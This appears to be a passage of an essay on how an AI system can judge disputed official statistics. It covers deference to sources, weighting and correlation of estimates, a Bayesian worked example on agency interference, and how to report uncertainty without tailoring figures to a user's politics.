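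Evidence of bias is also fairly easy to find. Goldman cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A source's interests suggest the likely direction of its error, but not the size. Rival sources have interests too. For example, a firm that sells its own price index gains customers when people distrust the official one.

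Counting experts is riskier. Goldman measures the value of an expert's word by a ratio:

strength of X's claim = P(X makes the claim if it is true) ÷ P(X makes the claim if it is false)

Suppose an economist calls an official figure false 80% of the time when it is false and 20% of the time when it is sound. When this economist calls a figure false, the odds that it is false are multiplied by 80 ÷ 20 = 4. If a second economist, equally accurate and working independently, also calls it false, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, for a total factor of 16. But if the second economist only repeats the first one's claims, and does so 40% of the time whether they are right or wrong, the second factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1, and the total stays at 4 even with a thousand such followers.

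Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. If the followers chose their leader after checking several economists' past forecasts, their choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable, even if they now repeat everything the leader says. People who repeat a politician's charge against a statistical agency have rarely chosen the politician that way.

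Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes the more damaging objection that novices need expertise to apply Goldman's criteria. A fluent debater can look like the better expert. Independence is especially hard to judge because good scientists constantly rely on each other's data and theories. People who reject climate science exploit this by calling their agreement groupthink. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

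An AI has one advantage over Levy's novice, which is that it can read the methods behind ten estimates in a few minutes and list the ones that use the same price data. It will have much more trouble telling whether economists who share a theory have examined it critically. In some fields, only an expert can test another expert. Nguyen calls these fields cognitive islands in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. Consumer prices are not a cognitive island, because anyone can check them in a shop, but the national accounts of a secretive country come much closer to being one.

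### Adopting a figure and learning from it

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes two forms of complete deference. If you treat a weather forecaster as an "expert", in his sense, you adopt whatever probability she gives:

P(rain, given that she says 60%) = 60%

If you have information that a forecaster lacks, you should treat her as a "guru" and adopt the probability she would give if she had it. In Elga's example, you have been secretly seeding the clouds, so you should think rain is more likely than she does. An AI treats the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) as a guru when it uses new tax records to correct an old payroll estimate, because BLS would make the same correction if it had the records.

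Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain eggplants, you should conclude that something has gone wrong with her. If she is drunk, her judgment is the problem, so asking what she would say with more information doesn't help. The same is true of an agency whose statisticians have been replaced by political loyalists.

When a source deserves only partial deference, Elga advises deciding how likely each side is to be right before working through the disputed question, and then keeping to that estimate. His argument matters for any AI inclined to overrule agencies. Suppose an AI disagrees with an agency 100 times and gives itself a 70% chance of being right each time. It would conclude that it had been right about 70 times and was therefore the better judge, without checking any of the answers.

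One objection to Elga's rule is that it makes people spineless, because intelligent people disagree about nearly everything. Another is that whoever read the evidence correctly is entitled to stick to their conclusion, which may be true but doesn't help an AI that doesn't know whether it read the evidence correctly. The rule does let people dismiss absurd answers. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one says they owe $28 each while the other says $280, the first needn't settle on a figure in between.

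Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose a test that does not require copying the source. You defer to a source if you would rather base your decisions on its figures than on your own. For a single quantity such as inflation, they require two things, for every value of t:

- if you learn that the source's figure is at least t, your own estimate becomes at least t
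- if you learn that the source's figure is at most t, your own estimate becomes at most t

They prove that you meet these conditions exactly when you expect the source's figure to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. The conditions allow small corrections. Suppose an agency reports inflation of 1%, 2%, 3% or 4% equally often, and its figures are right on average, except that inflation averages 2.8% when the agency reports 3%. An AI could defer to this agency and still answer 2.8% when the agency reports 3%.

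An agency that always takes ten points off inflation fails the test's second condition, because someone who knows about the bias will estimate 20% when the agency reports 10%. The figure is still informative, since adding ten points gives a good estimate, as Argentine households had worked out by 2012. An AI can therefore use an official figure as evidence even when it should not adopt that figure.

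The theorem describes a source worth deferring to, but it doesn't help an AI find one. Dorst and colleagues have proved the link with accuracy for sources that are reliable on only one subject, such as statistical agencies, but they only conjecture the link with decisions.

In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow proved that nobody can consistently defer to both a statistical agency and academic researchers, and average the two when they differ, unless they are certain the two will agree. Roughly, if you fully trust the agency, an agency figure of 10% must lead you to expect 10% from the researchers too, on average. If you fully trust the researchers, the reverse must hold. Both can hold only if the two figures are always equal. Gallow suggests either ranking the two sources or giving up complete deference to both, and Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *how to serve two epistemic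 masters*, explore imperfect trust as another solution. A company therefore can't tell its model to defer completely to both official statistics and the scientific consensus, and has to either say which takes priority or give each a weight.

### Combining two honest estimates

If two estimates are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one over the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

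weight ∝ 1 ÷ (standard error)²

Take an invented country where official inflation is 10%, with a standard error of 1 point, and a rival estimate is 12%, with a standard error of 3. The weights are 1 and 1/9, which is 90% and 10% once they add up to one:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 12% = 10.2%

The combined standard error is 0.95 points, slightly lower than the agency's own. A small university survey can improve an official figure a little, but giving the two equal weight would be a mistake.

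Now suppose the rival estimate is 24%. The same formula gives 11.4%, still with a standard error of 0.95, but it would be foolish to accept that answer. If both estimates were unbiased, a gap of at least 14 points would occur about once in 100,000 comparisons, so at least one of them is almost certainly biased. Averaging a sound figure with a biased one gives a biased result, so it is more useful to find out which estimate is wrong.

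### Ten critics who share a source

Before tackling that question, an AI has to decide how many rivals there are. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains how Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, approached this. They asked how many fully independent experts would leave a decision-maker with the same error variance as n experts whose errors have a correlation of r. If each expert has an error variance of v, the average of all n has a variance of:

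v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

The average of m independent experts has a variance of v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten dissenters with r = 0.8, m is 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2. Adding more dissenters hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives this limit for AI models that judge other models' work. In a milder example from INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, ten similar experts are worth two or three independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.26 to 0.44.

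The correlation r is between the experts' errors, not their answers. Two good thermometers agree because both follow the temperature, so their agreement is no reason to count them as one. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they would also be wrong together, for instance because both hang in the sun. r is likely to be high among economists who use the same supermarket data, and among international bodies that all republish the same official figure.

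An AI may gain little by asking several other models for their opinions, because models often make the same mistakes. If they have learned the same false inflation rate from the same web pages, a vote among them will confirm it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine AI judges, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not have raised that above about 2.6. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

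### The chance that somebody has interfered

Go back to the country with official inflation of 10% and a single rival at 24%. Suppose that agencies like this one suffer interference 2% of the time, and that interference would lower the figure by anything from 0 to 20 points, with every amount equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of interference once the gap is known:

P(interference, given the gap) = p × L₁ ÷ (p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₀)

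Here p is the 2%, L₁ is how likely a 14-point gap is if there was interference, and L₀ is how likely it is if there wasn't. (Strictly, L₁ and L₀ are probability densities.)

Start by assuming that the rival is certainly unbiased. Without interference, the gap should be near zero, with a standard error of √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 points. Fourteen points is 4.4 standard errors away, so L₀ is tiny, about 0.000007. With interference, a gap of 14 is unremarkable, and L₁ is 0.0486, just under one in twenty. So:

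0.02 × 0.0486 ÷ (0.02 × 0.0486 + 0.98 × 0.000007) = 99.3%

The gap alone seems to have proved the case. But now give the rival a 20% chance of being biased upward, again by anything from 0 to 20 points and independently of what happened at the agency. There are four possibilities:

| Agency | Rival | Chance beforehand | Likelihood of the gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Unbiased | 78.4% | 0.000007 | 0.000005 |
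| Honest | Biased | 19.6% | 0.0486 | 0.00953 |
| Interference | Unbiased | 1.6% | 0.0486 | 0.00078 |
| Interference | Biased | 0.4% | 0.0348 | 0.00014 |

The two rows with interference add up to 0.00092 out of a total of 0.01045, so the chance of interference is only about 9%. It is this low because bias in either source could have produced the gap, and the rival was ten times as likely as the agency to be biased in the first place.

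The AI then learns that the government has purged the agency's price statisticians. Suppose such a purge is 20 times more likely with interference than without it. The AI multiplies the interference rows by 20, and the chance of interference rises to about 66%. Without any rival estimate, the same news would have raised it from 2% to 29%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the 20% chance of a biased rival unless the row gives another value:

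| Change to the example | Chance of interference before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 66% |
| Interference has a prior chance of 0.5% | 2% | 32% |
| Interference has a prior chance of 10% | 34% | 91% |
| Rival has a 1% chance of bias | 67% | 98% |
| Rival has a 50% chance of bias | 3% | 41% |
| Rival's standard error is 6 points | 6% | 57% |
| Bias in either source can reach 30 points | 8% | 65% |
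| Bias in the rival can't exceed 5 points | 91% | over 99% |
| Purge is only 5 times likelier under interference | 9% | 32% |
| Purge is 100 times likelier under interference | 9% | 91% |

The result is very sensitive to assumptions about the rival estimate. Raising the assumed chance that the rival is biased from zero to 1% cuts the estimated probability of fraud from 99% to 67%, though few people would notice the difference between those assumptions. An AI that takes for granted that rivals are unbiased will therefore conclude there was fraud whenever someone publishes a number far from the official one. The best way to support an accusation of fraud is to show that the rival estimate is unlikely to be far wrong, as Cavallo did by showing that his online prices matched the official index in other countries.

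A second rival estimate helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose another group, using different data and with its own 20% chance of bias, also arrives at 24%. The chance of interference rises from 9% to about 43% before any news of a purge, and from 66% to about 94% after it. If the second group reused the first one's data and methods, neither chance would change.

None of these inputs is known precisely, and the 2% prior is the least certain. An AI should base it on the record of similar agencies with similar legal protection, then repeat the calculation with a lower and a higher value. If a modest change to the prior reverses the answer, the AI should not state that answer confidently.

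### Evidence that should move the estimate

Evidence against an official figure counts for more if an honest agency would rarely produce it. Honest agencies often change their methods, but they publish the new method and usually some figures on the old basis for comparison. They are much less likely to make an unexplained change just after bad numbers. They also let auditors in, so a blocked audit counts heavily against the figure unless there is an ordinary legal reason for it. Prosecuting rival estimators, as Argentina did, also counts against it.

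Contradictions within the official data, like those in Argentina's, are useful evidence because they don't depend on a rival estimate. Agreement between different methods, such as a household survey and a count of records, is stronger evidence than agreement between two surveys that use the same list of addresses.

An AI can't simply multiply these likelihood ratios together, because the rule that counts ten dissenters as about one also applies to pieces of evidence with a common cause. A government that purges statisticians is also likely to change their methods, so once the AI has counted the purge, the change of method adds less than it would alone. If each is 20 times likelier under interference than without it, the pair may be 40 or 50 times likelier, not 400.

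The AI should also count evidence against interference. Suppose an outside comparison detects interference 80% of the time and wrongly fails an index free of interference 5% of the time. If the agency's index passes, the AI should multiply the odds of interference by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the chance from 66% to 29%.

A politician's accusation that an official figure is rigged is weak evidence that it is, because politicians attack accurate figures as well as false ones. Suppose they would call an embarrassing figure rigged 40% of the time if it were rigged and 30% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, so an accusation raises a 2% chance of interference to 2.6%. Party colleagues who repeat the accusation add almost no evidence, because they would repeat it whether or not it was true. An accusation deserves more weight when it goes against the accuser's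 interest, as when a minister admits that a flattering figure is false.

### From an estimate to an answer

After news of the purge, the average of all the possibilities for inflation in the invented country is about 18%. But the true rate is probably near 10% or near 24%, depending on which source is wrong, with only about an 8% chance that it lies between 16% and 20%. Someone who budgeted for 18% would almost certainly have budgeted wrongly. An AI should therefore explain the dispute instead of answering 18%: "The agency reports 10%, and an independent estimate is 24%. The government recently removed the agency's price statisticians, so I think the higher figure is more likely, but I'm not sure."

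Before that news, when the chance of interference was 9%, the AI would only need to say that inflation is about 10% and that one private estimate is much higher. If the user only wanted a quick figure, the AI could leave out the private estimate.

Attributing the official inflation figure to the agency is appropriate when the statisticians have gone and nobody has yet made a rival estimate. The AI has good reason to doubt the official 10% but no better estimate to give, so it can honestly say, "The agency reports 10%, and there are signs of political pressure on it." Once good independent estimates exist, that answer is evasive. If two or three of them agree on about 24%, the AI should give that as the inflation rate and call the official figure false.

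A range works best when there are no gaps between the plausible values, as with China's growth. It can reflect differences in method as well as sampling error, but the AI should say when it does, because readers may otherwise mistake it for an ordinary margin of error.

Which figure the AI should give also depends on the decision it will inform. A tenant whose rent follows the official index needs the official figure, even if it is false, because the contract refers to it. A family deciding how much cash to keep at home needs the AI's best estimate of actual inflation. Even before the purge, the roughly 7% chance that inflation is more than twice the official rate may be worth mentioning to them.

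### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Agencies often publish figures without enough warning about error. The economist Charles Manski has criticised this for years, notably in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2015. He distinguishes between error that later data will remove, error that will remain because some people never answer the survey, and uncertainty about what a statistic means. A published margin of error usually covers only sampling error.

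Manski calculates the range of results that are possible if nothing is assumed about the people who didn't answer a survey. Suppose 69% of people respond and 4% of those who respond are looking for work. If none of the others are looking, the true share is 0.69 × 4% = 2.8%. If all of them are, it is 2.8% + 31% = 33.8%. Nobody believes the upper figure, and agencies have good reason to assume that nonrespondents don't differ much from respondents. But applying the 4% to everyone depends on that assumption, and an ordinary margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty about it.

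In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in *PNAS* in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that telling people a number was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source. The topics included immigration and global warming. One experiment took place on the BBC News website, and one was a preregistered replication with a national sample. Some participants saw only a number, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words.

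John Kerr and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered British experiments, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2022. They compared persuasive messages about Covid vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that included risks and uncertainties. Participants trusted the two vaccine messages equally, but trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more than the persuasive one. People who started with neutral or negative views trusted the balanced messages more on both topics. But the persuasive message won more support for nuclear power, so a source that wants to change minds still has a reason to leave out the uncertainty.

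A 2020 research review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling people about a margin of error tends to have neutral or positive effects, while telling them that experts disagree often has negative ones. An AI should therefore give ranges readily but be careful with phrases like "some experts dispute this". It should tell the user about a real dispute even if that lowers their trust, but mentioning a single politician's objection that has no data behind it lowers trust without any benefit.

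These experiments measured reactions to short texts from news outlets and official sources, and nobody knows how well the results apply to a chatbot that people consult every day. Still, the results suggest that "down 6,000 jobs, give or take about 120,000" is a better answer than "down 6,000 jobs, though these figures are uncertain". The answer with the numerical range is also more informative.

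### Whether the answer should depend on the user's politics

Reasonable people can disagree about interference after seeing the same evidence because they started from different assumptions. In the invented country, someone who put the chance of interference at 10% before the purge should put it at 91% afterward, while someone who started at 0.5% should end up at 32%. An AI can show a user this calculation with the user's own starting point. It should not guess that starting point from the user's political party and adjust its estimate to match without saying so.

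If the official figures are sound, an AI that tells a suspicious user "you're right that these figures are questionable" is saying something false. The concession might keep the user listening and leave them better informed, since people tend to reject answers that offend their politics. But adjusting answers this way also gives supporters and opponents of the government different inflation rates, and they will find out when they compare answers. Kerr's results suggest the concession is also unnecessary, since the sceptics in those experiments preferred the balanced message to the one that tried to persuade them.

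An AI can adapt its explanation to the user's concern without changing its estimate. A user who has heard that the unemployment rate leaves people out needs to know how it is defined, while one who has heard that somebody made it up needs to know how the survey works and who could tamper with it. A company can test its model by asking the same question many times, presenting the user as a supporter of the government in half the conversations and as an opponent in the other half. The wording may differ, but the figure, the range and the stated chance of interference should be the same.
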